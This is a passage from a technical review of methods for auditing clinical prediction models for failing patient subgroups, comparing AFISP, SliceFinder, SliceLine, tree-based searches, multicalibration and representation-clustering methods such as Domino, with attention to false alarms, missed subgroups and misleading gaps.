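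In the hospital audit, Subbaswamy and colleagues instead tested whether more data would improve the model's performance on subgroup 1. They added patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease to the training data, kept the rest of it fixed, and retrained the model. With 2,000 such patients in the training data, the model's AUROC on subgroup 1 was comparable to its AUROC on many other subgroups in the table, and its overall AUROC also rose. They concluded that more data would largely close the gap. However, the AUROC was no higher than 0.93 on any of the other subgroups, so the retrained model may still have been below the 0.944 minimum on subgroup 1.

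The extra patients also came from the four hospitals missing from the original training data, so retraining both increased the number of patients with these illnesses and added new hospitals. Adding the same number of other patients from the four hospitals would have shown which change mattered.

### Exhaustive search or a shorter list

For comparison, SliceFinder was run on the same model with combinations of at most two conditions, which gave it 34,716 candidates to search. This is the sum of 263 single values and their 34,453 possible pairs, so the 91 variables probably had 263 values in total. Allowing a third condition would have added about 3 million candidates.

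SliceFinder returned 748 subgroups. Subbaswamy and colleagues write that these included all 13 of AFISP's, but this is inconsistent with the settings they report. They set SliceFinder to ignore subgroups with fewer than 400 patients, and AFISP's subgroups 2 and 3 have only 310 and 306. SliceFinder's published rules should also have kept it from reporting both "sepsis" and "sepsis and anemia". Subbaswamy and colleagues may have used different settings for the run or counted close matches.

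Many of SliceFinder's 748 subgroups overlap heavily. An expert spending ten minutes on each would need about 125 hours to review them all, compared with about two hours for AFISP's 13. On a map of the subgroups by similarity, most of the 748 resembled at least one of the 13. The model's AUROC was about 0.9 or higher on the rest, so AFISP seems to have missed none of the worst failures that SliceFinder found.

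The researchers also ran a simulation with a planted flaw, because nobody knows which subgroups the deterioration model truly fails. They generated data with ten yes/no variables and fitted a model to them. In the evaluation data, they selected the quarter of cases in which two variables had particular values and flipped each of those cases' labels with a probability of one half. They report that, over 50 repetitions, SliceFinder found the planted subgroup 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

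These percentages can't be simple success rates, because 50 repetitions can only give multiples of 2%. They match the midpoints of the 95% intervals for 49 and 43 successes, so the actual rates were probably 98% and 86%. The reported p-value matches a test on the midpoints. The same test on the counts gives 0.027, while Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to so few failures, gives 0.059. The evidence that SliceFinder finds more is thus somewhat stronger than reported.

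The planted flaw was also far easier to find than a typical failure in a hospital. It affected 25% of the cases and made their labels useless, whereas each subgroup in the hospital audit contained 0.5% to 5% of the patients. With ten yes/no variables, SliceFinder had only 200 combinations to check.

AFISP's main advantage is speed. The authors timed AFISP and SliceFinder on a 64-core server, using between 25 and 5,000 yes/no variables. SliceFinder's run time grew much faster, as expected, since the number of one- and two-condition subgroups rises from 1,250 to 50 million over that range. They conclude that exhaustive search soon becomes impractical with many variables, many values or long combinations.

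SliceLine, an exhaustive search method by Sagadeeva and Boehm, avoids much of this work by ruling out combinations of conditions without checking each one. Adding a condition can never make a subgroup larger or increase its total loss. If only 20 patients have a certain diagnosis and the minimum size is 100, SliceLine can therefore skip every combination that includes that diagnosis. It also skips any combination that could not score worse than the worst subgroups found so far. On a cluster of computers, SliceLine searched 192 million rows of advertising data for combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, made repeat searches up to ten times faster by reusing earlier results when the data or the model changes.

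SliceLine's speed depends on its minimum subgroup size, which defaults to 1% of the rows except in small datasets. In the hospital audit, that would be 610 patients. Six of AFISP's 13 subgroups are smaller, including the four with the lowest AUROCs, so SliceLine would have skipped all six with this default. An auditor could lower the minimum, but doing so made the search more than ten times slower on some of Sagadeeva and Boehm's datasets. They also had to limit subgroups to three or four conditions on datasets in which many variables were strongly correlated, as diagnoses in hospital records often are.

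### A p-value that does not fit its interval

Subbaswamy and colleagues report that all 13 subgroups had AUROCs significantly below 0.944, with every p-value under 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests. This is not credible for subgroup 11, because its 95% interval (0.90 to 0.95) includes 0.944.

The study calculated each subgroup's AUROC in 100 bootstrap resamples and applied a one-sided z-test to the results. Each resample is a dataset of the same size drawn at random from the original patients, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the AUROC across resamples estimates its standard error, which is how much it would typically vary if the hospitals had treated a different set of similar patients. The interval for subgroup 11 is 0.05 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.013. Its AUROC of 0.92 is therefore 1.9 standard errors below 0.944,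 which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 before any correction.

The p-value would be far smaller if the test treated the 100 resampled AUROCs as independent measurements. The standard error of their average is 0.013 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.0013. The AUROC would then appear to be 19 standard errors below the threshold, and the p-value would be far below 0.0001 even after correction. But that smaller standard error measures only how precisely the average of the resamples has been estimated. With 10,000 resamples of the same patients, the gap would grow to about 190 standard errors. This is a conjecture about how the paper calculated its p-value, but it fits the reported numbers.

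The faulty p-values matter mainly for the subgroups at the end of the list. Subgroups 1 to 9 have intervals wholly below the 0.944 threshold, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the p-values. The upper limits for subgroups 10, 12 and 13 round to 0.94, which is close to the threshold. The intervals also don't account for the authors' use of the same patients to find the subgroups and to measure them, which tends to exaggerate gaps. They also ignore uncertainty in the threshold, which the authors estimated from the same evaluation data.

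### What the choice of variables decided in advance

Subbaswamy and colleagues describe every step after the choice of the 91 variables as automatic, but that choice limited which subgroups could appear in their table. More than 80 of the variables were illnesses, and 11 of the 13 descriptions include one. The only demographic variables were age and sex, so the search could not have returned a subgroup defined by race or insurance. The model was trained on data from one hospital and might have performed worse at the other four, but the variables described each hospital only by its size and trauma level.

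People also had to decide how to identify illnesses from the records, and diagnosis codes are an unreliable guide to who has a condition. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared codes with laboratory results. Among 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford, blood tests indicated anemia in 74.9%, but only 19.3% had a code for it. Across seven conditions, codes captured an average of about 20% of the cases indicated by laboratory tests. Coding also varied between hospitals. Among admissions of children, codes recorded anemia in 17.2% at Stanford and 1.6% at a Toronto hospital, while blood tests indicated it in 42.6% and 25.0%, respectively.

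If AFISP's variables came from such codes, "anemia" in its table covers only patients whose anemia someone chose to record. Patients with the same blood results but no code would count as not having anemia. The same search at a hospital with different coding habits might miss the subgroup or describe it differently.

Diagnosis codes can also reveal what happened later in a patient's stay. Coders usually assign them for billing after the patient has gone home, without noting when doctors made each diagnosis, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build prediction models. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone and reached AUROCs of about 0.97. Acute respiratory failure was among the strongest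 predictors.

The deterioration model made its predictions from the first data in each stay. If the codes came from the same stay, the subgroup with acute respiratory failure includes patients who developed it days later, and their respiratory failure may have been the deterioration that the model was supposed to predict. Developers could still use the subgroup to learn which emergencies the model fails to predict, but a doctor could not use it as a warning, because nobody would know at the time of the prediction which patients would belong to it.

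How people group the diagnosis codes also matters. "Nonspecific lung disease" appears in five of the 13 descriptions. It sounds like a catch-all category, and a doctor would want to know which diseases it includes before acting on it. It also shares a heading with acute respiratory failure in ICD-9, an older system of diagnosis codes. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest using such headings in future searches to reduce repetition. US hospitals replaced ICD-9 in October 2015, before the first stays in the audit, so someone probably had to convert the newer codes or group them under the old headings.

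SIRUS also requires some manual coding. Bénard and colleagues warn that decision trees tend to split too often on variables with many categories, which produces irrelevant rules. They advise users to drop such variables or merge their categories first. AFISP users would need to do this for a variable such as the main diagnosis, which can take thousands of values.

The choice of performance measure also affects which subgroups a search reports. Neher and Wolfson ran a tree-based search on several clinical risk models with three measures. The search selected age, sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class (a grade of heart failure after a heart attack) under all three, but the subgroups it built from them differed by measure. AFISP uses a loss to find the worst subset and the AUROC to judge the subgroups within it. If a model ranks a subgroup's patients well by risk but consistently underestimates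 those risks, the subgroup could have a high loss but an acceptable AUROC, and would then be left out of the final table.

### What a flat stability curve can rule out

Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that the stability curve can also be used to detect failing subgroups. If the curve stays nearly flat as the subset shrinks, they argue, there is no detectable failing subgroup that the chosen variables could describe. A falling curve would indicate such a subgroup, even if SIRUS could not find a short rule for it.

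When the curve shows the average loss, this argument is sound for large subgroups, because no subgroup that contains at least 15% of the patients can have a higher expected loss than the worst 15%. In the five-cell example, no such subgroup can average more than 0.40. The limit applies to every subgroup that *W* can describe, including those that join different variables with "or", such as "sepsis or anemia". Neither SliceFinder nor SIRUS searches for subgroups of that kind. The limit doesn't apply when the curve shows the AUROC, as in the hospital audit, because the patients with the highest expected loss are not necessarily the ones whom the model ranks least accurately.

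A model can fail on a small subgroup without moving the curve much. If the loss is 0.60 for 1% of patients and 0.10 for everyone else, the average loss is 0.105 overall and 0.15 in the worst 10%, because nine tenths of that 10% are patients with a loss of 0.10. The smallest subset with a reported figure in the hospital audit was 5%, or about 3,050 patients, and all 13 subgroups were smaller.

The curve also depends on the second model, which predicts the loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues caution in the sepsis study that this model may smooth over the high losses of a rare group, making the worst subset look better than it is. If the second model learned nothing, it would predict the same loss for everyone, and the curve would be flat however well or badly the audited model performed. Before trusting a flat curve, an auditor could plant a flaw of known size in the evaluation data and check that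 the curve falls.

Even an excellent second model is limited to the patients and variables it receives. If a failure depends on a characteristic missing from the record, patients with and without it fall into the same cells, which averages their losses together. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, AFISP cannot detect that a model performs poorly for patients with HIV if the evaluation data include few or none of them.

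## Simulation and statistical theory: false alarms, missed groups and misleading gaps

SliceFinder searched 34,716 candidate subgroups of the deterioration model's patients, but the audit could not show how many of its findings were false alarms or how many failures it had missed. Researchers can count both kinds of error in a calculation or simulation because they set the true performance gaps themselves.

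### Chance findings in a large search

A statistical test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. If the deterioration model had performed equally well on all 34,716 candidate groups, separate tests at that level would have flagged about 1,700 of them. The false alarms would come in clusters because many of the groups share patients. A few chance errors among patients with sepsis could cause "sepsis", "sepsis and anemia" and "sepsis and over 65" to be flagged together, and an auditor might take the agreement as confirmation of a real gap.

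A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each candidate would then need a p-value below 0.0000014 (0.05 / 34,716), which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the search below 5%. In a one-sided test, a gap would need to reach about 4.7 standard errors instead of 1.6.

Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. At a rate of 10%, an auditor who follows up 50 flagged subgroups should expect at most about five false alarms. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use this looser standard for flagging subgroups and a stricter one for certifying that a model performs adequately, because they consider wrongly certifying a model the worse mistake. Their main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants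 will reoffend. They examined 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age among 6,781 people, and flagged those whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average.

For certification, Cherian and Candès use bootstrap resamples of the evaluation data. In each resample, they calculate how far every subgroup's gap has moved from its original value, adjust for the subgroup's size, and record the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maximums sets the margin of error for all the subgroups at once. An auditor can then look at the results before choosing which subgroups to discuss, as long as those subgroups belong to the collection fixed at the start. However, the margin is wide for small subgroups.

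*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases certification on whether the confidence interval for each gap contains zero. Small subgroups have wide intervals, which usually contain zero whether or not the model is failing, so a model can be certified because the auditor has too little data. It would be safer to require the whole interval to lie within a tolerable gap.

### Failing subgroups that a test misses

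Suppose a subgroup contains 50 patients with the outcome, and the model identifies 40 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many patients with the outcome, or 200. If one patient in ten has the outcome, the subgroup would have to grow from 500 patients to 2,000.

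Correcting for a large search makes real failures much harder to detect. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.80 in general but 0.65 in a subgroup with 50 cases. A single test at the 0.05 level flags the subgroup if the model identifies 34 or fewer of those cases, which happens 72% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 34,716 candidates, the test flags the subgroup only if the model identifies 24 or fewer, which happens about 1% of the time. The subgroup would need about 260 cases for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of flagging it.

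Even large hospital datasets have too few patients in many subgroups when auditors combine characteristics. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict death in hospital among intensive-care patients and looked for subgroups in which their AUROCs differed. The test data covered 50,650 patients, but of the 156 subgroups with a sample-size estimate, only 57 had enough patients. The share with enough patients was 75% for subgroups defined by one characteristic, 31% for pairs and zero for combinations of three. No subgroup met the study's full criteria for high priority, but Adu Bonsu warns against reading this as proof that the models never disagree in ways that matter.

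Very small subgroups can also produce more false alarms than the usual formulas predict. In simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no true difference between the two models, Adu Bonsu's procedure wrongly flagged a difference in 60.6% of runs, about twice the predicted 29.2%. The observed and predicted rates were much closer in subgroups of 200 or more patients.

### Why a gap shrinks on new patients

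A search for under-performing subgroups favours those whose results are low partly by chance, so it exaggerates the gaps it reports. If 1,000 separate subgroups each have 50 cases and a true sensitivity of 0.80, the worst of them will typically show a sensitivity of about 0.60 by chance alone. Among new patients from that subgroup, the model's sensitivity would average 0.80.

The search also exaggerates real gaps, and a strict significance test increases the exaggeration. The subgroup with a true sensitivity of 0.65 passed the Bonferroni test only when the model identified 24 or fewer of its 50 cases, a sensitivity of at most 0.48. Whenever the search reported this subgroup, the apparent gap would therefore be at least 32 percentage points, more than twice the true gap of 15.

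The simplest remedy is to find subgroups in one set of patients and measure them in another. The second set was not used to choose the subgroups, so the search does not bias its estimates. Splitting the patients this way also reduces the number of tests. If only the 100 worst candidates from the search are tested in the second set, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.0000014. However, each step has fewer patients, which makes small subgroups harder to find and measure.

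Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, show how badly a search can do without this check. Their program looks for subgroups, defined by up to four conditions, in which a model has a low AUROC. It then compares each candidate with 1,000 random sets of held-out people with the same size and balance of outcomes. On census data from 48,842 people, a basic version of the search returned five subgroups that averaged 27 people each, with AUROCs about 0.92 below the overall figure. None passed the held-out test. On average, only about one person in each subgroup belonged to the rarer outcome class, so the AUROC depended almost entirely on where the model had ranked that person. Across the five datasets in the main results, one of the 25 subgroups this version returned was statistically significant.

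The full version favours larger subgroups with a more even balance of outcomes. On the census data, 77 of its 100 candidates passed, but none of 41 did on a dataset of only 690 people.

A preference for large subgroups could hide failures in small ones, so Siegl and colleagues tested for this by planting a single, very severe flaw. They reversed the model's ranking for 54 people, about 0.5% of the search data, which cut the AUROC in that subgroup from 0.90 to 0.10. The full version ranked the subgroup first, while the basic version missed it. But when the full version searched with either of two other performance measures, none of its results overlapped with the planted subgroup by more than 10%.

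Held-out data can also show whether a ranking of subgroups is stable. Adu Bonsu ranked subgroups in the test data by a score that combined the difference between the models' AUROCs with the death rate. That ranking had a correlation of 0.032, close to zero, with a ranking by AUROC difference in separate validation data. The two rankings used somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a hospital should not assume that the top subgroup in such a ranking would stay there in new data.

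### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson built significance testing into the search. Their unfairness tree, published in August 2026, repeatedly splits patients into smaller subgroups. Before each split, it tests for a difference in the discrepancy between observed outcomes and predicted risks.

To check whether the discrepancy varies with age, for example, the program sorts patients from youngest to oldest and keeps two running totals. One is the share of all deaths that have occurred up to a given age. The other is the share of all predicted deaths, which is the sum of the predicted risks up to that age divided by their overall sum. The test statistic is the largest distance between the two:

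*T* = max over *z* of | Σ *Y* for patients with *Z* ≤ *z* / Σ *Y* − Σ *ŝ* for patients with *Z* ≤ *z* / Σ *ŝ* |

Here *Z* is the audit variable, *Y* is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, and *ŝ* is the predicted risk. In this invented example, the model predicts the right total number of deaths but gets their distribution by age wrong:

| Age | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Running share of deaths | Running share of predicted deaths |
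|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 60 to 74 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| 75 and over | 50 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The largest distance is 10 points, so *T* is 0.10. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate *T* for every audit variable.
2. Shuffle the patients' outcomes and predictions 500 times, keeping each outcome with its own prediction but leaving the audit variables in place. This breaks any link between the variables and the model's errors. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a *T* at least as large as the real one.
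3. Choose the variable with the smallest p-value. If it is below 0.05 after a correction for the number of variables, continue. Otherwise, stop.
4. Split the patients at the value of that variable that gives the largest *T*.
5. Repeat within each part, up to five levels deep.

Choosing the variable before the cut-off stops the search from favouring variables such as age just because they offer many places to split. The number of shuffles needs to grow with the number of variables. With 91 variables, as in the deterioration audit, the corrected threshold would be 0.00055, and 500 shuffles are too few to measure a p-value that small.

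The statistic compares shares, so it does not detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone. If deaths exceed predictions by 10% in every subgroup, the tree makes no split, and the auditor needs an ordinary calibration check to find the problem. However, an error of five percentage points everywhere can cause splits, because it doubles a risk of 5% but raises a risk of 50% by only a tenth.

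### When treatment changes the outcome

Predictions can look wrong because doctors acted on them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 patients will die without treatment. Doctors give all 100 a treatment that halves the risk, and 15 die. The model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If doctors treat one subgroup more readily than another, this can create an apparent performance gap between the subgroups even when the model was equally accurate for both.

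Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The estimate combines two models. One, fitted to untreated patients, predicts outcomes from patient characteristics. The other estimates each patient's chance of treatment, so that untreated patients who resemble treated ones can be given more weight. With enough data, the estimate is right on average if either model is correct.

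This correction relies on assumptions that hospital records may not meet. The records must contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, but doctors often don't record their impression of how ill a patient looks. The records must also include untreated patients of every kind. If a hospital treats everyone above a risk threshold, its records contain no outcomes for untreated patients above that threshold.

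### How well the tree finds planted flaws

Neher and Wolfson simulated patients with ten variables and made the model overestimate risk in those with one or both of two yes/no characteristics. Each result below comes from 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients. The second column shows the size of the error for patients with both characteristics, who made up about 30% of the total.

| Planted flaw | Prediction when the true risk is 20% | Made any split | Split on a responsible variable | Found the combination |
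|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 22% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 24% | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Strong | 29% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false-alarm rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%. The tree detected a strong flaw in 94% of datasets, but it found both of the characteristics that together marked the worst-affected patients in only 29%. In most of the other datasets it found only one, which mixed the worst-affected patients with others and made the gap look smaller. The tree found both characteristics more often when there were more patients.

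The tree was less sensitive to errors that affected only one outcome. In one scenario, the model overestimated risk only for patients who would not have the outcome. At the strongest setting, this reduced the AUROC among patients with both characteristics to about 86% of its value among patients with neither. The tree made a split in 63% of datasets and found the combination in 7%.

Two features of the simulation probably made the task easier than a hospital audit. About 40% of the simulated patients would have had the outcome without treatment, whereas death rates in hospital are usually much lower. Each of the two characteristics also had its own effect, which made the tree more likely to split on it. In Kearns and colleagues' example of fairness gerrymandering, the disparity appears only when race and gender are combined. If a model overestimated risk for Black men and white women and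 underestimated it equally for everyone else, neither variable alone would show a discrepancy. The tree tests one variable at a time, so it would usually stop before making a split, whereas an exhaustive search of pairs would test each combination directly.

### The GUSTO-I results

Neher and Wolfson also tried the tree on GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack that enrolled patients between 1990 and 1993. They used data on 30,510 patients and six models that predict death within 30 days. They fitted the models on 20% of the patients, searched for subgroups in 60%, and checked the results in the remaining 20%.

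The models had similar AUROCs, between 0.78 and 0.82, but the tree found subgroups in which their calibration differed. One detailed model substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no previous cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 US patients whose heart attacks had less serious features. Most subgroups involved three or more variables. The two simplest models, which used only age and a grade of heart failure, tended to have more extreme gaps.

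Age, sex, blood pressure and the grade of heart failure mattered on every performance measure. A search based on sensitivity relied mainly on these four variables. A search for differences in calibration also regularly used country, time to pain relief, location of the heart attack and previous cardiovascular disease. A search based on precision, the share of patients classified as high risk who die, also used height and previous heart attacks.

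The gaps largely held up in the patients set aside for checking, especially after the researchers excluded subgroups of fewer than 50. But GUSTO-I was an easy test of the treatment correction because the trial assigned treatments at random, so doctors' judgements about risk did not decide who received which drug. Neher and Wolfson caution that gaps estimated during the search are exploratory, and they have not yet developed confidence intervals that account for the search.

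### Trees that search on other measures

Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, compare three other ways to build such trees. The first calculates the model's error for each patient, then uses a standard decision tree to predict that error. The other two split wherever the difference in performance between the two resulting groups is largest relative to its standard error. They grow a large tree, then remove branches that cross-validation does not support. Cross-validation repeatedly builds a tree on part of the data and checks it on the rest. One of them, PASD-2, can also search directly for differences in AUROC.

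The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each:

| Method | No true gap: made no split | One variable matters: correct tree | Two variables matter: correct tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tree on errors | 95.2% | 91.3% | 4.3% |
| PASD-1 | 91.5% | 86.4% | 7.4% |
| PASD-2 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 3.2% |

As with the unfairness tree, finding one relevant variable was much easier than finding a combination. When two variables mattered, each of the three methods recovered the correct four subgroups in fewer than 8% of datasets. PASD-2 rarely split on an irrelevant variable, but it often stopped too early. By default, it keeps a split only if the difference is at least roughly two standard errors. A lower threshold reduced missed splits but produced more false ones. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the unfairness tree because the simulated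 outcomes and flaws were different.

In the scenario with one relevant variable, the audited model was correct for everyone, but outcomes in one group were less predictable. Like AFISP, these trees can therefore single out patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, even when the model is correct. The unfairness tree would show no discrepancy here, because the predictions are right on average in both groups.

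Zhang and colleagues then used PASD to audit an established model that predicts lung cancer within six years, with data on 48,909 participants in a screening trial. Because the procedure divides the data at random, they ran it 1,000 times. It found no subgroups in 70% of runs, and they concluded that performance did not vary much. But it did find subgroups in the other 30%, so an auditor who ran it only once could have reported one without knowing that most runs would find none.

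### What theory can guarantee

Instead of looking for failing subgroups after a model is finished, developers can try to guarantee in advance that a large family of subgroups contains none. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced such a guarantee, called multicalibration. A developer picks a family of subgroups, such as all combinations of up to four recorded characteristics, and a tolerance α. The model is multicalibrated if, for every subgroup *S* in the family and every predicted risk *v*,

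| average outcome among members of *S* with prediction *v* − *v* | ≤ α,

apart from a small allowance for predictions that few members receive. The requirement to check each predicted risk separately matters. A model that gave every member of a subgroup the same average risk would be right about the subgroup as a whole but would miss its high-risk members. Multicalibration can catch this if the high-risk members themselves form a subgroup in the family.

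To achieve it, a program searches for a subgroup and a range of predictions where the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than α, shifts those predictions towards the average outcome, and repeats until it finds no more such gaps. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that correcting a model in this way need not make it less accurate overall. They also showed that the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. By their simplest bound, which they go on to improve, increasing the number of subgroups from 100 to 34,716 slightly more than doubles the data required, but halving the minimum subgroup size multiplies it by 64.

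Kearns and colleagues developed a similar guarantee for false-positive rates and for the rate at which a model selects people. They train the model using two competing programs: an auditor repeatedly finds the subgroup with the worst violation, and a learner adjusts the model in response. The size of a violation is the subgroup's gap multiplied by its share of the population. A 20-point gap in 1% of patients counts the same as a 1-point gap in 20%, so a model can meet the standard even if it has a large gap in a small subgroup.

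Both guarantees cover only subgroups that can be defined by the supplied variables. Suppose 10% of patients have an unrecorded condition that raises their risk to 40%, while everyone else has a risk of about 18%. If the condition is equally common in every recorded subgroup, a model that predicts 20% for everybody is perfectly calibrated in all of them, but it predicts only half the true risk for patients with the condition. Testing more combinations of the recorded variables would not reveal this error, nor would adding more patients.

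In practice, people also choose which recorded variables to use. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applies multicalibration to subgroups defined by protected attributes such as race and gender. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) uses 12 to 25 subgroups per dataset. The researchers formed some by dividing patient traits into ranges and others with an automatic selection procedure. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a similar correction of heart-disease and fracture models in more than a million patients each. The correction covered combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 patients per subgroup.

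The minimum subgroup size matters as much as the list of variables. The emergency-admissions study aimed for a tolerance of one percentage point in subgroups as small as 0.1% of the sample. In a dataset the size of the deterioration audit, the smallest of these subgroups would have 61 patients. If their true risk were 10%, the observed rate would have a standard error of nearly four points, so a correction to within one point would mostly fit noise. A 95% margin of error of one point would require roughly 3,500 patients, and more if they were also divided by predicted risk.

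*Clustered Calibration* (2025) identifies subgroups from what the model has learned, to try to cover those that developers did not think to specify. Developers do not have to list subgroups in advance, but the groups it finds may not correspond to any that a doctor would recognise.

### When a real gap misleads

A gap between subgroups can be statistically reliable and still be weak evidence about the quality of a model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and a 20% chance in another. Over ten days it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If every forecast above 50% is classified as "rain", the false-positive rate and the sensitivity are both 100% in the first city and zero in the second. These differences arise entirely because it rains more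 often in the first city. In the same way, subgroups with different disease rates will often have different error rates even when the predicted risks are equally accurate.

The AUROC has a related problem, because it depends on how widely risk varies within a subgroup. For example, two groups might each have an average risk of 30%. In the first, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%. In the second, half have a risk of 25% and half a risk of 35%. A model that predicts every risk exactly has an AUROC of 0.74 in the first group but only 0.56 in the second.

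This effect may explain part of the opioid model's higher AUROC for Black patients in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*. Black patients made up less than 5% of the data and varied more than white patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. To make the groups more alike, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two similar white patients, without using the outcome.

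| Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) |
| All white | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) |
| White, one match each | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) |
| White, two matches each | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) |

Matching reduced the gap by about 30% with one match and 45% with two, so more than half remained. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because the matched groups were much smaller and their intervals much wider. This supports the idea that differences between the patients inflated the gap, but does not show that they account for all of it. In the study's second model, the gap before matching was larger (0.71 against 0.59) but not statistically significant.

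They recommend adding a matched analysis whenever an audit compares AUROCs between subgroups. Matching shows whether the model works equally well for similar patients, while the unmatched AUROC shows how well it ranks the patients a hospital treats. Matching cannot adjust for characteristics missing from the record, such as unequal access to care. It can also remove a difference that an auditor ought to investigate. If Black patients in the study had more varied risks because some had received worse care, matching would make the model's performance look more equal without making their care any fairer.

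The cause of a gap also determines how to fix it. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model's predictions for a subgroup without asking why the predictions were wrong. Its examples include the Framingham heart-disease score, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers corrected the score by substituting averages from those populations, without discussing the cause. If a score overestimates risk because high-risk patients receive effective treatment, lowering their predicted risk could lead doctors to withhold the treatment that was keeping them well.

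## Controlled tests of grouping by learned representations

Searches of hospital records start from a table of named variables. A folder of X-rays comes with no such table, and the characteristic on which a model fails may not appear in any record. A search can still run without hand-built variables, in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image or signal into a learned representation, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases.
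2. A program clusters the cases whose representations lie close together.
3. The program ranks the clusters by how badly the audited model does on them.
4. A person or another program describes what the members of the worst clusters have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple version of this method, k-means clustering of X-rays, which worked for chest drains but not for joint disease. Researchers have since developed more elaborate versions of each step, which they test mostly on models with deliberately introduced flaws.

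### How Domino forms and names its clusters

Domino, the best-known method of this kind, takes its representation from a separate network instead of the audited model. That network is trained on pairs of images and texts to give an image and its description similar numbers, so it learns which differences people consider worth mentioning. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained other networks on chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They did the same for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, using 6,254 recordings with neurologists' reports.

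Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has a typical representation, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of model predictions. The program looks for the clusters that make the observed data most likely, by maximising

Σ*ᵢ* log Σ*ⱼ* P(*j*) · P(*zᵢ* | *j*) · [ P(*yᵢ* | *j*) · P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*) ]^γ

Here *zᵢ* is the representation of case *i*, *yᵢ* its true label, *ŷᵢ* the audited model's prediction and *j* a cluster. The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the representation. At γ = 0 the program clusters cases by similarity alone. A higher γ favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of error, even if the cases look less alike.

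Suppose a model that detects pneumothorax relies on chest drains, and the representation is a single number. Two clusters of equal size each have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Cluster A (with drains) | Cluster B (without drains) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical representation | 0 | 2 |
| Cases with a pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Cases the model calls positive | 90% | 20% |

Suppose the model missed the pneumothorax in an X-ray with a representation of 0.5. Based on its representation alone, the X-ray is 2.7 times as likely to belong to A as to B, so the probability of B is 27%. But a negative prediction is eight times as likely in B (80% against 10%). With γ = 1, this raises the probability of B to 75%. With γ = 10, the factor of eight becomes 8¹⁰, about a billion, and the program is almost certain to put the X-ray in B.

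Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. Even at this value, the representation can outweigh a missed diagnosis, because it contains up to 256 numbers and small differences in each number multiply. For example, if each of 128 numbers favoured A by a factor of only 1.22, together they would favour it by a factor of more than 100 billion. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the clusters look incoherent and to raise it if the model does not fail on them.

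Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by the absolute difference between their true labels and the model's predictions, summed over the classes. For example, a cluster that scores |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4 ranks above one that scores |0.9 − 0.9| + |0.1 − 0.1| = 0.

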